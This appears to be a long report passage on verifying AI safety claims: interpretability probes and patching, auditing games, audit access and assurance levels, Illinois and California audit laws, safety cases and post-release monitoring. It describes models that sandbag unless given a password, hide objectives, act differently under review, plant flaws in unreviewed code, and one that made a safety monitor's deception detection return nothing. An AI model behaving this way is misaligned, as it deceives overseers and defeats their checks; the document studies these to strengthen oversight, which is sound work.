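4. Choose a cut-off and test the probe on new responses, preferably of a kind that the first set did not include.

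A probe might flag a program that looks sound to every reviewer if the coding model's activations while writing it were typical of deliberate sabotage. Getting labelled training examples is the hard part, because researchers usually have to create them by training or instructing a model to commit sabotage. A probe also finds only a correlation, so it may respond to something that merely accompanied sabotage in the labelled examples, such as a topic, or to information that the model never uses.

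Activation patching tests for causes. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, set out the usual procedure. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". If "Mary gave" replaces "John gave", the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the original sentence and save the activations.
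2. Run the altered sentence and measure F, the strength of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".
3. Run the altered sentence again, but replace the activations of one component, k, with those saved from the original.
4. Measure F again and calculate the effect of the patch:

Δ(k) = F(altered sentence with k patched) − F(altered sentence).

If F rises from −3 to −1, the effect is 2, and component k seems to carry some of the information about who gets the drink. Researchers repeat the measurement for many components and call the set that produces the behaviour a circuit. In a related method called ablation, they remove a component's contribution and see what the model can no longer do.

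An examiner could take the coding model's activations from a prompt without signs of review and patch them into a run with such signs. If the model then planted a flaw, the examiner would have exposed a tendency that output tests with those signs could not reveal. If it did not, the evidence would be weaker, because the examiner might have patched the wrong component. Patching can also push a model into states that no real input produces, and Lan and colleagues warn that this can create spurious effects.

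Researchers can compare a model before and after training by giving the same inputs to the finished model and to a copy saved before some stage of its training. They compare the activations directly, or apply the same probe or patch to both copies. This could show whether the coding model acquired a new internal response to signs of review during that stage. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an encouraging result by Minder and colleagues, whose AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred what the fine-tuning was about significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. However, a comparison misses anything already present in the earlier copy, and Heidari and colleagues found that models distinguished tests from real use before any fine-tuning.

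### From a good probe to a useful alarm

The best numerical results that Seth and Sankarapu cite come from a 2025 study of deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probes read the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. They separated honest from strategically deceptive responses in realistic scenarios involving concealment. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and the probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a study of reasoning models in which a probe's signal for refusal fell sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model wrote its answer, so an examiner who saw only the answer would have missed the change.

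What an alarm means depends on how common deception is. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 responses, the results would be:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The probe would still save reviewers a lot of work, since they could find 95 of the 100 deceptive responses by reading about 1% of the total. But a regulator could not treat an alarm as proof of deception, or its absence as proof of honesty.

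A probe's AUROC does not depend on how common deception is or where the examiner sets the cut-off, so two probes with the same AUROC of 0.95 can differ enormously in value. Suppose one probe scores 95% of deceptive responses above every honest response and the other 5% below them all. It can catch 95% of deception with no false alarms. Suppose the other probe scores 5% of honest responses above every deceptive one and the rest below them all. It has to flag that 5% of honest responses before it catches any deception, so if 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, at most about 2% of its alarms would be true.

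### What auditing games have found

Auditing games test a whole investigation by having one team search for a property that another has planted. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a game by Marks and colleagues (2025) that used a model trained to exploit flaws in how its developers scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found the objective. Seth and Sankarapu add that the teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did much better than the team denied access to data. Because that team lacked both data and interpretability tools, the game cannot show which kind of access made the difference. The result could also be due to chance, since a single random failure among four teams would fall on the team with the least access 1 time in 4.

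Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents about the model, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In each investigation, the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then named ten possible behaviours, and succeeded if any matched the real one. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

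With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools worked without activations. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and presented these in ways that an ordinary chat window does not allow:

| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text, without the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
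| Forcing the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

Tools that used the model's internals helped only with some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. When the training against confession was stronger, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

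Some of these failures came from the investigating agent rather than its tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can label. In a model that cheated by writing the expected test answers into its code, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might make better use of internal evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not test linear probes for deception, activation patching or before/after comparisons, so their results are not direct evidence against Seth and Sankarapu's three methods.

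The benchmark has a more basic limit for claims that a behaviour is absent, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the agent always named ten candidates. The results show how often an auditor finds a hidden behaviour when there is one, but not how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model or when it could reasonably stop looking.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic audit of five versions of a Claude model. Researchers had trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, but not to escape detection, and the other two were benign. An automated agent ran the audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to judge the results, and classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and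 below 50% for the benign models.

The automated agent's scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts usually identified the other two's sabotage, but that evidence was lost when the agent averaged over thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor had made the monitor's deception-detection functions return nothing. The audit drew on the models' actions and written reasoning, and sometimes on forced openings to their answers, but not on their activations. Treutlein and colleagues say subtler sabotage that could pass for honest mistakes would be much harder to detect.

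*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an AISI game about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests. One team prepared five models for the final round and trained the sandbaggers to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The game therefore had a definite answer, since the other team had to flag any case in which a model scored at least 10 percentage points lower without the password. One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on a broad range of tasks, and another, Oak, on a narrow one. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This is evidence that outputs can be insufficient, but it does not by itself show that internal methods succeed.

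| Study | Result | Whether success required activations |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's deception probes | 95–99% of deceptive responses caught at 1% false alarms | Yes |
| Marks's hidden-objective game | Three of four teams succeeded | Unclear, because access to data also differed |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 58.0% success with the best tool | No, though internal tools helped with some models |
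| Treutlein and colleagues | All five models correctly classified | No |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Black-box access insufficient | No success to attribute |

Seth and Sankarapu cite the first four studies in this table as proof that narrow mechanistic evidence is already practical when the developer cooperates. The deception probes support that claim, and Marks's game may as well. The saboteur audit does not, because it used no mechanistic evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found such evidence less useful than well-chosen prompts.

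Developers already use some internal evidence. According to METR, Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 drew on interpretability as well as simulated scenarios. METR still disagreed with Anthropic, mainly about how sensitive the assessment was. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and noted that the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour.

### A pilot with three lines of evidence

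Seth and Sankarapu want to find out whether outsiders can reproduce mechanistic evidence and tie it to specific governance claims. Their voluntary pilot has six elements:

- *P1, claim:* The provider claims that its model reliably does something in a given context. The verifier must be able to decide whether this is true on a set of test cases that it controls. The example is refusing detailed help with making a biological weapon.
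- *P2, evidence:* Besides refusal rates, the provider supplies a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, a patching result that identifies components whose removal reduces refusal, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.
- *P3, thresholds:* The verifier or another independent body sets minimum standards in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95 on unseen concealment scenarios. Ablation must change refusal by at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal-rate distribution. The before/after comparison must show an increase of any size.
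- *P4, reproduction:* The verifier repeats each analysis in secure hardware, following the provider's published code, and logs any deviation.
- *P5, budget:* The parties fix the amount of computing beforehand, for example one day on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor.
- *P6, publication:* The verifier publishes a report whether or not it reproduces the results.

Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and small-scale patching feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. That may be optimistic for the largest of these. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in the common 16-bit format, and Schnabl and colleagues reported that secure graphics processors did not yet support models too large for a single processor. Seth and Sankarapu call full patching "aspirational" for models above 405 billion parameters. They also call before/after comparisons aspirational when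 these need the original base model, which developers have commercial reasons to protect. By their account, verifiers may not yet be able to complete one of the three required lines of evidence.

P1 creates a larger difficulty. A verifier can check whether a model refuses a set of dangerous requests by sending them and reading the answers. There is no comparable set of cases for checking whether a model has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu exclude claims that a verifier cannot evaluate in this way, so they seem to exclude the absence claims that motivated their proposal. A claim that a model reliably refuses is closer to the decomposable claims for which they consider behavioural evidence sufficient.

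A provider could try to rewrite an absence claim to satisfy P1, for example by claiming that its coding model reliably writes sound code when nothing in the context suggests a review. The verifier would then need cases that contain no such suggestion, and with them an ordinary test of outputs would be strong evidence. The pilot could still be a sensible first experiment, because researchers can best check a new method where they know the right answer. But success would show that the method can explain refusal, not that it can detect hidden objectives.

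The thresholds fit the example poorly. Seth and Sankarapu took the AUROC requirement from Goldowsky-Dill's results on deception, but the probe in P2 recognises requests that call for refusal, and it is not obvious what concealment scenarios would reveal about it. The standard for ablation depends on how much refusal rates vary. If they vary by only 1 percentage point around an average of 99%, a fall to 97.5% meets it, although the component responsible then explains very little of the model's refusal. Random error alone would produce some increase about half the time, even if training had no effect on the internal structure.

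### Same model, same tool, different answers

Under P4, the verifier follows the provider's code and so repeats the provider's analytical choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices can matter. It tested whether two competent analysts who examined the same system with the same tool, but chose different reasonable settings, would file the same explanation with a regulator.

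Mahale used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Software searched for the circuit responsible. The analyst had to choose the search objective, how to remove a component, how to alter the sentences, how to measure success, how to set the circuit's size, how to word the prompts, and which random seed to use. Every option came from a published implementation.

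The plan, which Mahale registered before the main experiment, contained 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven search objectives did not run at all in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, the size rule admitted no circuit. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit, and a fixed program turned it into a statement of the kind a provider might include in its technical documentation under the EU AI Act. The statement named the layers mainly responsible for the behaviour and the size of the circuit. (The Act asks for the "general logic" of the system, which a provider might well describe without any circuit.)

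Let N be the number of combinations that produced a statement, and n_c the number that produced statement c. The share of pairs that disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Mahale found that 73.2% of pairs disagreed. The most common of the nine statements, with 41.1% of the total, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if a large enough share of the reasonable analyses lead to it. Even the most common statement fell far short of the loosest standard in the study, 80%.

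Fixing any one setting did not solve the problem:

| What every analyst has in common | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model, task and tool | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Way of removing a component | 70.1% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The analysts' statements described different mechanisms, rather than one mechanism in different words. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and the circuits succeeded or failed on the same sentences barely more often than chance would predict. But the circuits were not arbitrary. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for circuits chosen at random.

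The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. The size rule discarded combinations unevenly, so one of the four measures of success supplied 52% of the surviving results instead of the intended 25%. The calculation behind the 73.2% figure gives every combination equal weight, but auditors trained in the same methods would probably favour the same few settings, so the figure is not the probability that two real auditors would disagree.

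In practice, researchers sometimes reach conflicting explanations. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

### Why fixed settings would not be enough

A standards body could remove the disagreement in Mahale's study by prescribing all seven settings, so that every competent analyst would report the same finding about GPT-2 small. They might all report a circuit in the early layers under one set of settings and in the late layers under another. Either finding would be reproducible, but that would not show which explanation was right.

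In Mahale's data, all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement. Random circuits of those sizes also produced only one statement, because they were large enough to touch every component of the model. The analysts would have agreed even if the software had found nothing, so their agreement is not evidence that it worked.

Researchers also need a reason to think that their result identifies the mechanism they name. In *Position*, a paper about causal claims in interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) distinguish validation from identification. A patch that changes a model's answer as predicted validates the prediction. To conclude that the patched component is the mechanism, a researcher must also assume that the patch did not activate some other pathway. Lin and Liu cite work by Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's behaviour by patching the direction in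 its activations that seemed to represent a feature. Activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect, so the experiment could not show that the feature was the cause.

A researcher who uses probes followed by ablation also has to assume that the concept occupies a small part of the activations and that the ablation removes all of that part. If the ablation changes nothing, the model may lack the concept, or the concept may be spread across many other places. Claims that something is absent from a model therefore face the same difficulty whether researchers examine its internals or test its outputs.

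Lin and Liu searched ten interpretability papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report the same result for a larger set of 30, but that evidence is weak because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) found that readers could take roughly half of the interpretability claims it examined as stronger than the evidence supported. It attributes this to the field's unsettled terminology and does not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

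Lin and Liu want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one of them, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. These requirements would improve the pilot with little extra work. A verifier could then look for a second pathway or try a different way of altering the prompts, instead of only rerunning the provider's code. Seth and Sankarapu's fixed computing budget is partly meant to stop verifiers from searching endlessly for an unfavourable result, but a tight budget could also prevent them from checking whether a favourable result survives other reasonable settings.

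### One fragile assurance for another

Seth and Sankarapu warn that their own proposal could replace fragile assurance with "mechanistic fragile assurance". A probe's results can be perfectly reproducible, and an ablation can have a predictable effect, even if neither identifies the computation that makes the model safe. Regulators might then trust a safety claim more because it came with what looked like a causal explanation. Providers would also have an incentive to train models that produce tidy probe results, whether or not the structure behind those results matters in real use.

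They reply that no single line of evidence is decisive, but that the probe, the patching result and the training comparison provide convergent evidence when they agree. This is reasonable up to a point. Probes only observe the computation, and patching addresses this weakness by intervening in it. A provider would also find it harder to manipulate three results than one.

The more the lines of evidence overlap, the weaker the reply, and in the pilot they overlap considerably. The training comparison measures when the probe's direction or the circuit emerged, so it depends on one of the other two results. If the probe responds to vocabulary about weapons instead of whatever leads the model to refuse, the comparison may only show that safety training made the model more sensitive to that vocabulary. The provider also supplies the code for all three analyses and probably uses similar prompts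 in each.

Suppose each of the three lines of evidence has a 10% chance of passing when the claim is false. If they are independent, all three will wrongly pass 0.1% of the time. If the training comparison always agrees with the probe, the rate rises to 1%. If a flaw in the shared prompts makes all three pass together in 5% of cases, the rate is at least 5%, or 50 times what it would be if they were independent.

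Seth and Sankarapu propose falling back on narrower claims only if the pilot cannot make mechanistic evidence sufficiently reproducible. But the danger they describe is evidence that reproduces well and is still wrong, which would not trigger the fallback. Their list of findings that would change their minds includes a more relevant test, which is whether the pilot shows that the three methods distinguish aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones no better than good behavioural tests do.

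Researchers could begin that comparison now, since Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models. They would need to add harmless models and not tell the auditors which were which. The auditors would need to try the three methods both separately and together, to see whether the methods fail on the same models. Even so, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations, so planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find.

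### Whether explanation should decide deployment

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that even good mechanistic evidence should not be the basis for permitting a company to deploy a system. They point out that societies license surgeons on evidence of competence, monitor their results, hold them liable and can withdraw their licences, all without a theory of how a surgeon's brain produces each decision. They propose a similar regime for each specific use of an AI system. Authorisation would have to be limited to a stated domain, independently checkable, monitored, accountable, open to challenge by the people affected, and revocable. A system that failed any of these six requirements would not qualify, however well it met the others.

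They support this with a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between the detection of hazards in a model's internal representations and the model's output behaviour. The model's activations could contain the information that a case was dangerous even when its answer did not reflect it. This is a good reason not to infer safe behaviour from a successful probe, but it is also the reason for examining activations.

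Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, but they argue that understanding a model does not imply control over it and that such evidence cannot be sufficient for every deployment. These are good reasons not to make interpretability the only test, but they don't help a verifier decide whether a particular model has a hidden objective. A probe could be useful for that decision even if nobody could use it to correct the model.

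Konrad and colleagues would not authorise consequential autonomous use of a system whose outputs nobody can credibly check, but they would still allow it to assist a named person who remains accountable. Under that rule, the coding provider might sell its model for work that a programmer reviews. For security-sensitive work that nobody reviews, the provider would need an independent check on the finished code, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would not be enough.

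## Access, audits, safety cases and narrower claims

If neither tests nor probes can establish that the coding model has no tendency to plant flaws in unreviewed work, its provider can stop claiming that it has none. The provider can also let outsiders examine the model and its records, set out its own reasoning so that others can find the weak step, and keep monitoring the model after release. Each addresses a different weakness in the evidence.

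| Weakness | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy reporting | The provider left a bad result out of its record | Independent audit |
| Poor reproducibility | No outsider can run the tasks on the same version of the model | Structured access |
| Poor validity | Reviewed work is weak evidence about unreviewed work | A narrower claim, or a safety case that shows which evidence is missing |
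| Limited coverage | Nobody tested the model on old banking software | Wider access and more time |
| Change after release | The provider updates the model a month later | Monitoring |

### Claims that fit their evidence

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a capability is present or to set bounds on bias and robustness, but not to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A rule based on this division could accept repeatable tests as support for a bound on bias but not as proof of honesty. It would also have to cover claims that a dangerous capability stays below a certain level, which have no row of their own in Seth and Sankarapu's table of claim types. For these claims, the rule could specify how hard testers must try to draw the capability out.

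The coding provider's original claim was that its model has no tendency to insert hidden flaws when it expects no review. Suppose that its reviewers also took part in a blind trial and found 40 of 50 flaws that another team had planted. The provider's evidence would then support a claim like this:

> Version 2.1 of the model completed 10,000 tasks drawn at random from a named collection. Testers removed the signs of review listed in the appendix, reviewed every finished program and found no planted flaws. On tasks drawn the same way, the model plants flaws in fewer than 4 programs in 10,000 (95% confidence), if reviewers catch 80% of such flaws. This test does not show how the model behaves when nobody will review its work.

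The figure of 4 in 10,000 comes from adjusting the rule of three for imperfect reviewers. If reviewers catch a share s of planted flaws and find none in n programs, the true rate is below about 3/(s × n). With s = 0.8 and n = 10,000, that bound is 3.75 in 10,000. If the model hides its flaws better than the other team did and reviewers catch only 40% of them, the bound doubles to 7.5 in 10,000.

The narrower claim omits the assurance that some customers most wanted. For example, it doesn't cover a bank's plan to let the model write payment software overnight with no reviewer. The bank has to pay for reviews, give the model less sensitive work or accept an unmeasured risk. That risk was just as large under the original claim, but the bank had less reason to look for it.

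Narrowing also has a drawback for everyone else. If a regulator accepts the narrow claim for every use, the provider has little reason to find out what its model does in unreviewed work. A rule could prevent this by permitting only the uses that supported claims cover, similar to Konrad and colleagues' proposal to authorise each use separately.

### What wider access adds

When Casper and colleagues made their case in early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of the most advanced private models had mostly consisted of submitting inputs and reading outputs. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

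Black-box auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately either. Suppose the coding provider runs a filter that removes suspicious code from the model's answers. An auditor who sees only the filtered answers cannot distinguish a model that never plants flaws from one whose flaws the filter catches, and a customer who runs the model without the filter could receive code with planted flaws.

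Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should disclose their access and methods, and that closer scrutiny needs white-box and outside-the-box access. To limit leaks, they suggested letting auditors run any analysis through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests work on any system regardless of its internal design and expose less of the developer's property. These advantages are a good argument for making black-box tests the minimum.

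Charnock and colleagues turn the general case for access into three levels that a contract or regulator could name:

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information supplied | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | The developer's standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Test methods and sample sizes, error rates of safety filters | A significant jump in capability |
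| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code's three standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes as corresponding to their access levels. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators who get one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators never saw.

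Researchers define access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count the ability to train a model further as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count training on an evaluator's own data as grey-box. A "grey-box audit" could therefore include or exclude further training, which is one of the best methods for bringing out dormant capabilities, so readers need a list of what the auditors could do.

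They also need to know what the developer told the auditors. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gave METR some context, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With the full internal reports and transcripts, an evaluator could check for faulty methods or a misleading selection of results.

Training records may be more useful than another round of tests for checking the claim about hidden flaws. As in the earlier Bayesian example, an outsider who strongly suspects a hidden tendency keeps much of that suspicion after the model passes a test. Training records could show that the suspicion had little basis, or that some stage of training rewarded the model for behaving differently under review, which should increase the suspicion.

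### How much an audit assures

Wider access makes a thorough audit possible, but the auditors still have to use that access and report what they find. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Work involved | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with black-box access and some private information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
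| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
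| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including inspection of hardware | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

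Auditors assess the company as well as the model. This improves coverage, because a company can create risk with a model it uses only internally. An audit at AAL-2 would also check that the model in public use is the one the auditors examined.

The levels mainly rank how well an audit guards against mistakes and deceit by the *company*. Auditors also examine the model more closely at the higher levels, looking for deliberate underperformance at AAL-2 and carrying out extensive interpretability research at AAL-3. But even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues count unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties. An auditor could prove that the coding provider ran all 10,000 tasks, reported every result and released the version it had tested, and still not know what the model does when nobody reviews its work.

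### Audits in law

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, SB 315, had passed the legislature by the end of May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026) and had become law by July. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

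Law firms' summaries of the Act differ on what the auditor has to check. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with all of the Act's obligations and an assessment of the company's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), quoting part of the statute, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini both describe an audit of compliance with the section on the developer's own safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes an audit of whether the developer has "substantially complied". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* goes furthest, describing audits that examine the model's risks and mitigations.

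If the audit covers only the framework, the auditor checks only whether the developer kept its own promises, and a developer that promised little would find it easy to pass. Even on Skadden's wider reading, the auditor's opinion would cover the developer's compliance with the law, not the safety of its model.

The Illinois Act is stronger as a remedy for untrustworthy reporting. Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. California's SB 53 gives no outside auditor a right to see what developers redact. The Illinois public will see much less than the auditor, because the developer must publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report.

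California passed two audit laws of its own in September 2026. The governor approved SB 813, on independent verification organisations, on 9 September, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The trade publication CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how such organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. As CIO Dive describes them, the two laws provide a framework for audits, whereas Illinois requires developers to commission them.

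*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a way to assess "potential safety risks". How far it does so depends on the standard the assessors apply, because even an expert auditor needs a standard that requires the right evidence. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill covered two kinds of audit, one to verify compliance with state law and one to assess a system against an "advanced safety standard". The state would have designated the auditors for their expertise.

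Companies have also made voluntary promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could watch training and release decisions as they happen, which would improve coverage and make it harder for a company to leave out bad results. The pledges' value depends on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish what they find. Working every day alongside the people they judge could also weaken the evaluators' independence.

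### An audit that complies and misses its purpose

Jin and colleagues' study of DNA-analysis software shows how an audit can satisfy a standard without answering the question the standard is meant to address. The standard, ASB 018, treats the software and its user as one system. A DNA sample from a crime scene may contain material from several people. An analyst has to estimate how many before the software can calculate how strongly the sample points to a suspect, and a wrong estimate can change the result.

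Two laboratories, in Palm Beach and Maryland, tested the software by giving it the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. A New York laboratory used its analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Several of those samples produced false negatives, in which the result pointed away from a person whose DNA was present. The New York report argued that a trained analyst would notice odd intermediate results and rerun the software, but the laboratory did not test whether analysts do this.

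There were other shortcuts. A memo in Colorado's report suggests that the software's developer carried out some or all of the audit. Three of the reports did not set out to test mixtures of DNA from relatives, although laboratories often receive such samples and the software is more likely to link the wrong person to them.

Jin and colleagues deliberately read each requirement in the most permissive way when they judged the five reports compliant. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five predate the standard. The study therefore shows what the standard allows, but not how most laboratories behave or how a strict assessor would have judged the reports.

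An auditor of the coding model could make the same mistake. The provider might argue that its customers' programmers will catch any planted flaw, and the auditor might record that the provider had "addressed" the risk. To test this argument, the auditor would have to give programmers finished code containing planted flaws and count how many they caught. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify such minimum activities and who must carry them out, and that people other than the intended users help write the standards. Such standards would be useful in Illinois, where auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" although, as Brundage and colleagues observe, the field's standards are still nascent.

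### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One common format separates the claim, the evidence and the argument that connects them. The coding provider might begin with this:

- *Claim:* The model is safe enough to write payment software that nobody reviews.
- *Evidence:* Reviewers found no planted flaws in 10,000 programs.
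- *Argument:* The model behaves the same way whether or not anybody will review its work, and a rate of planted flaws below 4 in 10,000 is tolerable.

In a safety case, the provider has to write down the argument that links its evidence to its claim, which it could leave out of an ordinary report. An assessor can then ask what supports each half of the argument. The provider has no evidence for the first half, and for the second it has to explain why a bank should tolerate up to 400 planted flaws in a million programs.

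In its review of Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4.6, METR similarly rated each claim separately, so Anthropic could see which step needed more evidence.

A case that depends on several steps is no stronger than its weakest step. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in each of two steps and 50% confident in a third. The assessor can be at most 50% confident in the whole argument, and if the steps are independent, only about 40% confident (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). More evidence for the two strong steps is often the easiest to collect, but it could not raise that confidence above 50%.

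When a step in a safety case lacks evidence, a provider can write "expert judgement" next to it, and the document will look as complete as one backed by an experiment. Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases built on behavioural tests for decomposable claims. They object to such cases for absence claims, because the tests bound only the model's outputs in the test environment. The objection is sound for a case that relies on those tests alone, but a provider could also cite training records or inspections of unreviewed work. A case may also rest on limits outside the model, such as a system that runs code only after an independent program has checked it.

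Safety cases give auditors something definite to verify. At AAL-2, auditors would check most or all parts of the company's case against direct evidence.

### Monitoring after release

Every claim that a model is safe to release includes a prediction that customer use will test. Suppose the coding provider predicts that its model will break fewer than 1 in 100 existing programs. Three months later, an inspector examines 1,000 randomly chosen customer jobs and finds 25 broken programs. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a sample this bad would occur less than once in 10,000 tries, so the prediction was almost certainly wrong for these customers. The provider can then find out what its test tasks missed.

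Monitoring also catches changes that testers could not have anticipated before release, such as an update to the model or a new kind of customer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. They suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and using automatic checks for behaviour that can change daily.

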